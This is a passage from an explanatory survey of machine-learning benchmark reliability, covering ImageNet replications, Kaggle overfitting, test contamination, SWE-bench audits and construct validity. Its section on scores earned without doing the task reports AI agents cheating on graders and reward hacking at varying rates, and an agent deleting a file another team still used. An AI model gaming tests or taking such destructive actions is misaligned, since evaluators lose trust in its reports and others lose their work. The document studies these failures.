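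The other explanation is that models resemble one another. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that a typical pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. Models with the same accuracy but independent errors would agree on only 62%. If a set of test images happens to suit one model, it suits similar models too, so testing them all adds few chances for a lucky score. Even without counting similarity, a sharper version of the bound shows that 257,397 models of average ImageNet accuracy, fixed in advance, can be tested on the same 50,000 images with a 95% chance that every score is within 1 percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold. The mathematical guarantees are weaker for methods designed in response to earlier scores, so the effect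 of reuse had to be checked in practice.

### Rebuilding ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets for ImageNet (10,000 images) and CIFAR-10 (2,000 images) by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in about the same period. They paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed the right object, using instructions close to the originals. They then used the old and new images to test published models from about a decade of research.

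Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by about 10 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. But the order of the models barely changed, as these ImageNet results show. Fisher vectors are an older technique that neural networks replaced.

| Model | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
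| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 23 | 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 65 | 65 |

The drop is large by the standards of the field. ImageNet's organisers also used a looser score, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's top five guesses. On that score, the best model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, about the level of the best competition entries of 2013 and 2014.

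If researchers had been learning the test, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had the most years of feedback behind them. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. On ImageNet, the results lie close to the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so a model that was 10 points better on the old images was about 11 points better on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. Recht and colleagues concluded that reuse was an unlikely cause of the drop and that the new images were probably harder.

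They illustrate how harder images can lower every score and leave the order intact. Give each model a single level of skill, s, and let the difficulty of the images have an average μ and a spread σ. The model's accuracy is then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the function from the normal curve that turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. With σ = 1 and μ = 0, a model with a skill of 1 scores 76% and a model with a skill of 0.5 scores 64%. If μ rises to 0.5, they score 64% and 50%. Recht and colleagues don't claim that real models work this way, but the formula fits their results well.

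The formula also helps with the objection that the CIFAR-10 slope is partly a ceiling effect: scores near 100% have little room to differ, so the gap between old and new accuracy shrinks. The best model's error rate nearly tripled on the new test set, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while an early network's roughly doubled, from 11.5% to 22.5%. By that measure, the newer model declined more. But on the formula's scale, before Φ turns skill into a percentage, both models lost about 0.45, which is what uniformly harder images would produce.

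Reuse might still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would make the old scores too high without affecting the ranking. Recht and colleagues say that their experiment can't exclude this.

### Why the new images were harder

The choice of photographs had a surprisingly large effect on scores. Recht and colleagues recorded what share of the workers had picked each image as an example of its class, then built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool and checked all three for wrong labels. In the set closest to the original, workers had picked the average image 73% of the time, and models scored 11.8 points lower than on the old images. In a set with an average of 85%, models scored 3.2 points lower. In the set of the most recognisable images, with an average of 93%, they scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. That 14-point range is about as large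 as the gap between AlexNet's weakest successors and the best network in the study.

The main comparison may overstate the drop in scores. Only about ten workers judged each photograph, so an image could reach a given level of agreement partly by luck and be harder than its votes suggest. *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)* (2023) cites an estimate by Engstrom and colleagues that the real drop is less than 3.6 points.

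A statement like "this model recognises 83% of objects" means little without details of how the researchers chose the pictures. That choice matters especially for claims that models have matched human accuracy. In a small test on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that people did about equally well on the old and new images that were hardest for the models.

### Thousands of entries on Kaggle

Rebuilding a test set risks changing its difficulty. The competition site Kaggle avoids this by dividing each test set in two, usually at random. Contestants see their score on the public part throughout the competition, and Kaggle uses the private part only to decide the winners. If contestants overfit to the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

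*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 entries each. It studied 34 of these, scored by simple accuracy, in the most detail. In most of the 34, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within 2 points and was as likely to be negative as positive. The most popular competition received 35,247 entries, and even the top tenth of them showed little sign of overfitting.

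Five competitions had larger gaps, but all had obvious defects. In one, the organisers had not split the data at random. The others had little data, such as a public test set of 90 examples or brain recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 10,000 test examples, far more than the 30 problems in AIME'24.

The study found mild overfitting. In two of the four largest accuracy competitions, the public and private scores of the top entries differed by about 1 point, and in one of these the public scores were higher. Differences too large to be explained by chance were also more common among top entries than among teams' first attempts. An error of 1 point hardly matters to a reader who wants to know roughly how good a model is, but it is enough to undermine a paper's claim of a half-point improvement.

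In Kaggle competitions where the fresh data came from the same source as the reused test data, scores held up, unlike on the rebuilt ImageNet. This makes it more likely that harder images, not reuse, caused ImageNet's drop. But Roelofs and colleagues deliberately did not study rankings, because close competitors can change places through noise alone. Blum and Hardt had earlier compared the first-placed entry in a Kaggle competition on judging photo quality with each of the next nine, and only the eighth and ninth were significantly different from it.

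### A data set designed to be unlike ImageNet

A new sample of similar photographs can't show whether progress on ImageNet carries over to other images. So Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built ImageNot, a data set about the same size as ImageNet but different in nearly every other way. They chose 1,000 classes that don't appear in ImageNet, such as "cleats" and "batter", and took 1,000 images for each from a huge collection of web pictures. A program selected the images by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels.

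They then trained nine well-known network designs from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet to designs of the early 2020s. They gave every design the same tuning budget, fixed beforehand so that they couldn't keep adjusting a model until it reached its expected place. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same order on both. Their improvements over AlexNet were also nearly identical on the two data sets, with a correlation of 0.99.

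The exact match probably involved some luck, since a few of the designs have very similar scores. Salaudeen and Hardt also chose designs that were already famous, so we can infer little from their result about the many ImageNet papers that reported small gains and were soon forgotten. They mention earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues, who found that accuracy on smaller, older image collections correlated strongly with accuracy on ImageNet, but that the order of the models only partly matched.

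Rankings also become less reliable as a benchmark approaches saturation. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected better labels for the original test images. Accuracy on the old labels predicted accuracy on the new ones well for the weaker half of the models tested, but less well for the best models, some of which matched the new labels more closely than the old labels did. At that level, scores on the old labels partly reflected how well a model reproduced ImageNet's mistakes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* similarly finds that changing the scoring rule leaves ImageNet rankings mostly intact but affects finer comparisons.

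### Hardt's case for benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and co-author of several of these studies, has made the most developed defence of benchmarks, at greatest length in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). In an essay for the institute, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians say that a test set should be kept locked away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet and competed over them for years. Hardt accepts the usual complaints, including that benchmarks reward gaming and that scores give a distorted picture of what models can do. But he argues that benchmarks can reliably rank models, because rankings replicate to a surprising degree even though scores do not.

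Part of Hardt's argument is that if progress in artificial intelligence is real, benchmarks must have worked, because competing on them has been the main way the field advances. This can't help settle whether the progress is real, because it starts from that premise. The replications are better evidence, since they would have come out differently if the field had only been memorising test images. Hardt or his close collaborators ran most of them, but the experiments had clear ways to fail, and Kornblith's group independently found a similar correlation.

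A shared benchmark can also expose a lack of progress. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an American defence agency's first speech-recognition benchmark showed in 1987 that the most advanced AI could not beat supposedly "dumb" statistical methods. Re-tests later exposed a similar lack of progress in search and recommendation.

### What a stable ranking leaves open

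Each model on a leaderboard combines a network design, a size and a training recipe, and the ranking compares these combinations. Salaudeen and Hardt used the version of each design that had scored highest on ImageNet, such as the 152-layer ResNet instead of the 18-layer one, and started with the recipe that went with it. The recipe for VGG-19 used 90 passes through the training data, while the one for ConvNeXt used 600 and added several techniques for altering and blending the images. The stable order therefore shows that later combinations beat earlier ones on very different pictures, but not how much the new designs contributed.

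Size can't explain the whole ranking. MobileNet, a small model designed for phones, ranked above VGG-19 on both data sets. But its training recipe included 600 passes through the data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its design.

For the same reason, stable rankings don't refute the re-tests in which the ranking disappeared. Some metric-learning papers, for example, gave the new loss function a stronger network than the old one. The new combination would probably win again on fresh photographs of birds, even if the new loss contributed nothing. Fresh data can test whether a result holds beyond one set of images, but finding out what caused the result requires re-running the comparison on equal terms.

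The two bodies of evidence are compatible because they concern different kinds of comparison. On ImageNet, researchers compared whole models on one set of images with one scoring rule, and the differences were large. The nine designs in the ImageNot study span 28 points on ImageNet, an average gap of 3.5 points between adjacent ranks, while the standard error from the choice of 50,000 images is about 0.2 points. In research on agent evolution, the differences between methods were often smaller than the variation between individual runs, and pruning papers had no common protocol.

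ImageNet rankings were unstable where the differences were small. PNASNet and NASNet were 0.4 points apart on the old images and level on the new ones, and they swapped places near the top of the table. These results are good evidence that ResNet-152 classifies photographs better than AlexNet, but they give little reason to believe that one of two nearly equal models is better, or that a particular component caused the difference between them.

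### Rankings of language models

Hardt does not think the stability of the ImageNet years extends to language models. Models now train on different and often unknown material, some of which may resemble the test. They also perform many kinds of task, so developers combine dozens of tests into one ranking. His essay compares this to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates, and voting theory shows that every method of combining the votes has faults. The more the tasks differ, the more sensitive the overall ranking becomes to changes that should not matter.

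Adding weak models can even change which strong model comes first. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average place on three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so A's average place is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Then two weaker models join. They finish behind both A and B on the first two tasks but between them on the third, which pushes A down to fourth on that task. A's average is now 2 and B's is still 1.67, so B leads although neither model has changed. A leaderboard can avoid this by averaging scores instead of places, but then tasks with widely spread scores count for more than tasks with close scores.

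The formula that gives each model a single level of skill shows why models were easier to rank on ImageNet. If one number describes each model, every reasonable test puts the models in the same order. When one model is better than another at mathematics but worse at translation, each needs at least two numbers, and their overall order depends on how much weight the benchmark gives to each skill.

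Hardt's last concern is who will mark the answers as models overtake the people who evaluate them. Developers already use language models as judges, but these judges favour their own answers. Researchers can correct for this bias with a small number of human judgements, but when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would.

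## Leaked questions and grading loopholes in language-model tests

ImageNet researchers reused their test images for years, but they trained their models on a separate, shared set of images. Language-model developers each assemble their own training set, mostly from the public web, where benchmark questions often appear, sometimes with their answers. A model may then answer a question correctly because the answer was in its training text. This is called contamination, and it is the most direct form of the test leakage included in the first section's sum.

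People outside the company usually can't tell whether test questions leaked into a model's training data. *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2025) found that most models have no public figures on this overlap, and outsiders can't measure it without the training data. Developers can check their own data, and some do. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. But checking these added tasks can't show whether test questions were in the web text used earlier in a model's training.

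### Copies, near copies and practice

Exact copies of test questions are the easiest to remove. Developers commonly delete any training text that shares a long enough run of words with a test question. A paraphrased question gets past that filter, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in a short review of the problem. A training set built from a benchmark can also get past it, because it may carry over the content of the questions without repeating their wording.

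Training a model on tasks similar to those in a test is different from training it on leaked questions. A developer who knows that an important benchmark uses multiple-choice questions can train the model on thousands of other multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and don't consider it malpractice. Developers can also do it indirectly, as those of Gemma and Llama 3 did when they chose their mixtures of training text partly by comparing the benchmark scores each mixture produced.

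The method in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) openly uses benchmark questions to choose training data. It ranks web documents by their resemblance to the questions and favours the highest-ranked ones. Even those documents had a similarity of only about 0.5 to the closest question, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so the training text contained few near copies of the test.

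Unlike memorising answers, practice helps a model with new questions of the same kind, so the higher score is real in that sense. But if part of the gain on a knowledge test came from getting used to the format, the score is misleading as a measure of knowledge.

### Fresh questions of equal difficulty

Researchers without access to the training data can check for leaked questions by writing a new test as hard as the old one and seeing whether scores drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* for GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Their new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems written by people without help from language models.

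Most of the work went into making the two tests equally hard. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and had to write a new one with the same number of steps. Other workers then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem for which the answers differed. Finally, the team removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

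Several checks suggest that the new problems closely matched the old ones from GSM8K. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, workers solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models that predate GSM8K, and so can't have trained on it, did about equally well on both tests.

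The worst models scored 8% lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly every version of Microsoft's small Phi models and of the French company Mistral's models did worse on the new problems. Models with larger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the exact text of the GSM8K questions, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. But the strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about as well on both tests. Even the models with large drops could solve unfamiliar problems. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of GSM1k, about as many as a model with over 25 times as many parameters.

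Small drops in this study mean little because a model with 80% accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 points on 1,205 questions, and its score on the old test has error too. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern with less work by changing the numbers in GSM8K questions and counting reasoning errors. These errors rose by 6 points for Gemma 2 2B and 4 points for Mistral 7B, but by about 1 point for Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o. They fell by 2 points for two models, so differences of that size may be chance.

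Annual competitions supply new questions for free, but nobody ensures that the exams are equally hard from year to year. Every model in the earlier table of AIME results scored lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one. Either a harder exam in 2025 or earlier exposure to the 2024 questions could explain most of the drop.

*ConStat* (2024) estimates how far a model's score exceeds what its results on comparable tests would predict. The chat version of Qwen 1.5 with 72 billion parameters scored 64.7% on the science test ARC, an estimated 12.6 points above the prediction. The uncertainty is large, with a lower bound of 7.6 points. Such an excess can come from training on similar questions as well as on leaked ones.

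### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case involves SWE-bench, a programming test. Each task comes from a real bug or feature request that volunteers dealt with in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the description and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a change. The changed code must then pass all of a set of hidden tests, which check that the problem is solved and that everything else still works.

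The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many tasks that a good programmer could fail through no fault of their own. OpenAI had three experts examine each of 1,699 tasks and in August 2024 released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported scores on it for nearly every major model. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The highest score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the benchmark.

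OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a detail that the description never mentioned. One test imported a function called get_annotation, so correct solutions that gave the function another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description had not requested. One task described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

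These faults made models look worse than they were. They affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a perfect programmer who had never seen the fixes might score only about 84%. That score could be even lower, since the engineers did not review the other 362 tasks.

Leaks, by contrast, can raise scores by helping a model meet test requirements that the task description omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the tests required an unstated parameter named edit_only, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that this parameter had appeared in a particular later version of the software. If leaked knowledge explains all 31 solutions, it added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score, about as much as the record had risen in six months. Some of the solutions may have been good guesses, though.

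OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models (its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) about every task. All three could reproduce details of the original fix or the task description for some tasks. Because GPT-5 had access to the solutions, OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much in its questions. The examples are convincing evidence that leaks occurred, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recall or how much this raised its score.

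The company concluded that improvements on the benchmark "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real software work. Its evidence supports the narrower claim that a difference of a few points between models scoring near 80% is weak evidence of which is better. The company also said in the same statement that the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress after its release, when scores were further from the ceiling.

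### The replacement had similar faults

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder leaks. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI audited the test's public tasks in July 2026, judged about 30% of them to be broken and retracted its recommendation. By then, the top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

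By a rough calculation from those numbers, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%. The current record-holder must therefore have passed broken tasks worth at least 10 points, through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory. But even if it passed every broken task and the earlier record-holder passed none, at least 27 of the 57 points gained must have come from tasks that the audit considered sound.

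Developers now mention the problem themselves. Ganhotra quotes a note to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 results from April 2026 about "evidence of memorization" on SWE-Bench Pro, and a footnote in which Anthropic says its screens flag some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. He wants every published score to come with audit results, including a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. OpenAI didn't publish task-by-task results for either of its audits, so other researchers can't calculate that second score. Private tests avoid leaks but are harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal programming test and disclosed nothing about its contents, so outsiders can't check it for faults like those in the two public tests.

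### Scores earned without doing the task

Because an agent has files, tools and sometimes internet access, it can also find an answer during the test that it was supposed to work out. The American standards agency NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent uses information that would not be available in the real situation the test imitates. An agent may instead satisfy the grading program without doing what the user wanted, which is usually called reward hacking. The faulty spreadsheet grader described earlier made this easy.

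*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a July report from the security company Dreadnode, examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Stricter instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still had passes that involved cheating.

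The lower figure probably understates what the models could do, since some of them might have solved the same tasks legitimately if no shortcut had been available. Kouremetis contrasts the result with NIST's earlier finding of cheating in 0.3% of logs from a similar test. The two figures differ partly because NIST's is a share of all logs, while Dreadnode's headline figure of 37.1% is a share of successful attempts. NIST also warned that its review could have missed cases.

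Cheating rates currently differ greatly between models. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The table also uses figures from a Ukrainian news report on the results, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

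| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8 |

How often an agent cheats depends on which shortcuts a test leaves open and how hard the task is to do honestly, so nobody can correct a model's score on another benchmark by subtracting these percentages. Gray Swan also counts conduct that has little to do with scores. In one of its scenarios, according to Faisal, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Still, the rates range from under 1% to over 60%, so two models with equal scores on a poorly guarded test may have cheated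 at very different rates.

### The same practice for every model

Evaluators probably cannot detect every leak and every kind of practice, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving all models the same practice before the test. They compare this with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners accustomed to high altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

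They tested 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. To compare older and newer models fairly, they fitted the equation

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

where r is the score from guessing, C is the computing power used in training and c is the point at which scores begin to rise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of the newer models at equal computing power. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The group then trained every model on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for one test and 600,000 maths problems for the other. The advantage became small and statistically insignificant, mainly because the older models improved so much.

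An experiment with the question format suggests that practice mattered more than leaked questions. In the usual version of two other benchmarks, ARC and the common-sense test HellaSwag, the evaluator checks which possible answer the model assigns the highest probability, instead of having it choose a letter. Newer models had no advantage in this format, but they had a large one when the group rewrote the questions as lettered multiple choice. On MMLU, which normally uses letters, the advantage disappeared when the group removed them. Memorised facts should have helped in both formats.

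The group compared the best accuracy that models from before and after November 2023 reached at each level of training computation. Once every model had been given practice training, the improvement was only about one-sixth as large. This result covers only training efficiency, and models also improved in other ways. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters roughly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion after a similar amount of training computation, and the smaller model is much cheaper to run.

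Giving models equal practice before a test also makes their rankings more consistent across benchmarks, which bears on Hardt's worry that language-model rankings are unstable. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Equal practice raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks ranked about 88% of pairs in the same order on average, instead of 76%. A single underlying factor then accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's largest ones.

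*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) applied the idea to reasoning models. The method trains a model on a single solved example, then has it practise on the test questions without the answers, rewarding whichever answer it gives most often. Other teams had further trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, and in published results their versions beat the original by 27 points on average. That lead almost vanished after every model had practised, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger model's solutions, kept a consistent advantage.

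Letting models practise on the test questions may seem to repeat the fault it is meant to correct. Wang and Heckel checked this by using half of a test for practice and scoring the other half, and the results were nearly the same. A harder problem is that this practice is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics, much like the training that several of the other versions had received. The experiment may therefore show that the original model can learn the same skill quickly, rather than that it already had it. A user who can't retrain the model still gets better answers from the trained version.

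Practice can also reveal ability that an ordinary test misses. Wang and Heckel tested general-purpose models on a benchmark of hospital cases. The models did poorly at first, but after practice with the format, their accuracy was comparable to doctors'.

### When leakage creates a trend

A common reply to all this is that leaks raise scores without making them rise over time. If every model has the same 5-point bonus, the difference between last year's model and this year's is still correct. A simple formula shows when this holds. Suppose a model would answer a share p of the questions correctly by itself, has memorised a share ℓ of the test, and gets all the memorised questions right. Then

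score = p + ℓ × (1 − p)

If 20% of a test's questions have leaked and a model gets all of those right, an improvement in its true accuracy from 50% to 80% raises its score from 60% to 84%. The measured gain is 24 points instead of 30, so constant leakage makes progress look slower. Leakage adds less to a better model's score because that model would have answered most of the leaked questions correctly anyway. At a true accuracy of 95%, it adds only 1 point. The strongest models in the GSM1k study could therefore have seen as many test questions as the weaker ones and still shown almost no drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation, since Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without signs of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have protected only that model from leaks.

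Leakage creates a false trend when newer models have had more exposure than older ones. If the leaked share of questions, ℓ, rises from 0 to 30% and ability stays at 50%, the score climbs to 65% with no improvement. Exposure to a public benchmark plausibly grows over time, because copies and discussions of its questions accumulate online and later models train on later versions of the web. Practice had the same effect in the comparison by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, where newer models had apparently practised more and so seemed to make better use of computing power.

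Cheating can make progress look faster or slower than it is. If Google's newer agents cheat much less, as the gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon suggests, some of the older model's scores may have included more unearned passes, and comparing the two models would understate the improvement. This is only a possibility, because the models may differ in other ways.

The safest way to compare an old model with a new one is to test both on questions written after both were trained. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, makes this possible by recording when each problem appeared. The new questions don't have to be exactly as hard as earlier questions, since both models are tested on the same ones.

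## Whether a higher score means a more useful system

Anyone who uses a benchmark score to choose a system infers that the higher-scoring model is better at the ability the benchmark is named for, such as reasoning, and that a model with more of that ability will be more useful at work. Either inference can be wrong even if the test is run perfectly, with no leaked questions and no fooled grader.

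### From a score to an ability

Researchers cannot measure reasoning directly and can only estimate it from its effects. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls such abilities constructs, a social science term for theoretical quantities of this kind. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for personality tests, which also measure traits that can only be estimated indirectly.

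GSM8K's makers wanted its school word problems to measure multi-step reasoning, and they counted an answer as correct if the final number matched. A model that reasons well can still lose marks by misreading a problem or making an arithmetic mistake. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they are less comfortable with treating a high score as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

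A simple model shows how researchers can check this kind of claim:

score on a test = λ × ability + skills that only this test needs + chance

Here λ is how strongly the score depends on the ability. If two mathematics tests both have a high λ, models that do well on one should do well on the other (convergent validity). Both should correlate less with tests of other abilities, such as translation (discriminant validity).

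Discriminant validity is hard to show for language models. In the earlier study that gave 61 models equal practice, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation across 24 benchmarks. So a mathematics test may rank models well mostly because it reflects their overall strength, as many other tests would. The score would still help someone choose a strong all-round model, but it would add little evidence about mathematics in particular.

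A higher score is weaker evidence of progress when the ability being measured is broader. Researchers treated ImageNet and the language benchmark GLUE as measures of progress in "visual understanding" and "language understanding". In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compare such popular benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street story that claims to display everything in the world, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They accept that the benchmarks are useful, but argue that any data set is too specific, finite and tied to its context to measure a general ability.

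The main problem with a benchmark is how its tasks are chosen, not that it has a finite number of them. A poll of 1,000 voters can represent a country because the pollsters know who the voters are and can sample them at random. Nobody has a list of the tasks that make up language understanding, so a benchmark's makers choose tasks that seem important or are easy to get. The results of a specific test can still carry over further than its contents suggest, as ImageNet's model rankings did to the entirely different classes of ImageNot. But both datasets only test sorting photographs, which is a small part of what people use vision for.

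### What 445 benchmarks measured

Bean and colleagues looked at how often benchmark makers deal with these problems. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, for work on language-model benchmarks. A language model screened the 2,189 results, and 29 experts read the 522 that remained, keeping 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

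Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning, so two tests of it can rank the same models differently without either being wrong. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their test measured what they claimed, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

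Questions were often chosen for convenience, and 12.3% of the benchmarks used only data that was easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school math competition used in many tests of reasoning models. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems have numbers that are easy to work with, and a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles large numbers.

These counts describe what the papers contain, and a test can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. The experts also had to use judgement, and two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference, including some of those that developers cite most. But the re-tests of reasoning models and agents showed the same shortage of statistics, so it probably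 isn't an artefact of the sample.

### From an ability to useful work

Fewer than 10% of the 445 benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Some newer benchmarks do, such as the Remote Labor Index, which is built from paid freelance projects. With benchmarks that don't, a buyer has to guess how much the tested ability matters in the job.

Suppose that across the models on sale, test scores correlate at 0.8 with an ability, and that ability correlates at 0.7 with usefulness in some job. If the ability is the only thing connecting the test to the job, the correlation between score and usefulness is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The score then accounts for only 0.56², or 31%, of the variation in usefulness, even though both of the original correlations are fairly strong.

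Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, trace part of the problem to two different reasons for testing. Researchers mostly want to know which learning method is better, while someone who plans to use a model wants to know what will happen when it is used among particular people, machines and rules. Hutchinson and colleagues sampled 200 papers on language and vision from leading conferences between 2017 and 2021, of which 195 evaluated a model. In 175 of these, the test data came from the same source as the training data, which is seldom the case in real use. Only 31 papers reported statistical significance, and 26 reported any kind of error bar.

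Hutchinson and colleagues list six assumptions that people rely on when they treat accuracy on test data as fitness for use. For example, users must care only about the model's direct consequences, and a single number must capture those consequences. The easiest assumption to check is that all mistakes are equally bad. An invented example has two screening programs and 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill.

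| Program | Ill patients missed | Healthy patients flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 92% |
| B | 20 | 80 | 90% |

Program A misses 60 ill patients and raises 20 false alarms, while program B misses 20 and raises 80. A is more accurate because it makes fewer errors in total. But if missing an ill patient does as much harm as ten false alarms, A does 60 × 10 + 20 = 620 units of harm and B does 20 × 10 + 80 = 280, so the clinic should choose B.

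Their sample predates today's chatbots and consists of research papers, so it doesn't show how companies test models before using them. A researcher who wants to understand a learning method may also be right to ignore clinics, but it is a mistake to use that researcher's results table to decide which system to buy.

### Saturated benchmarks

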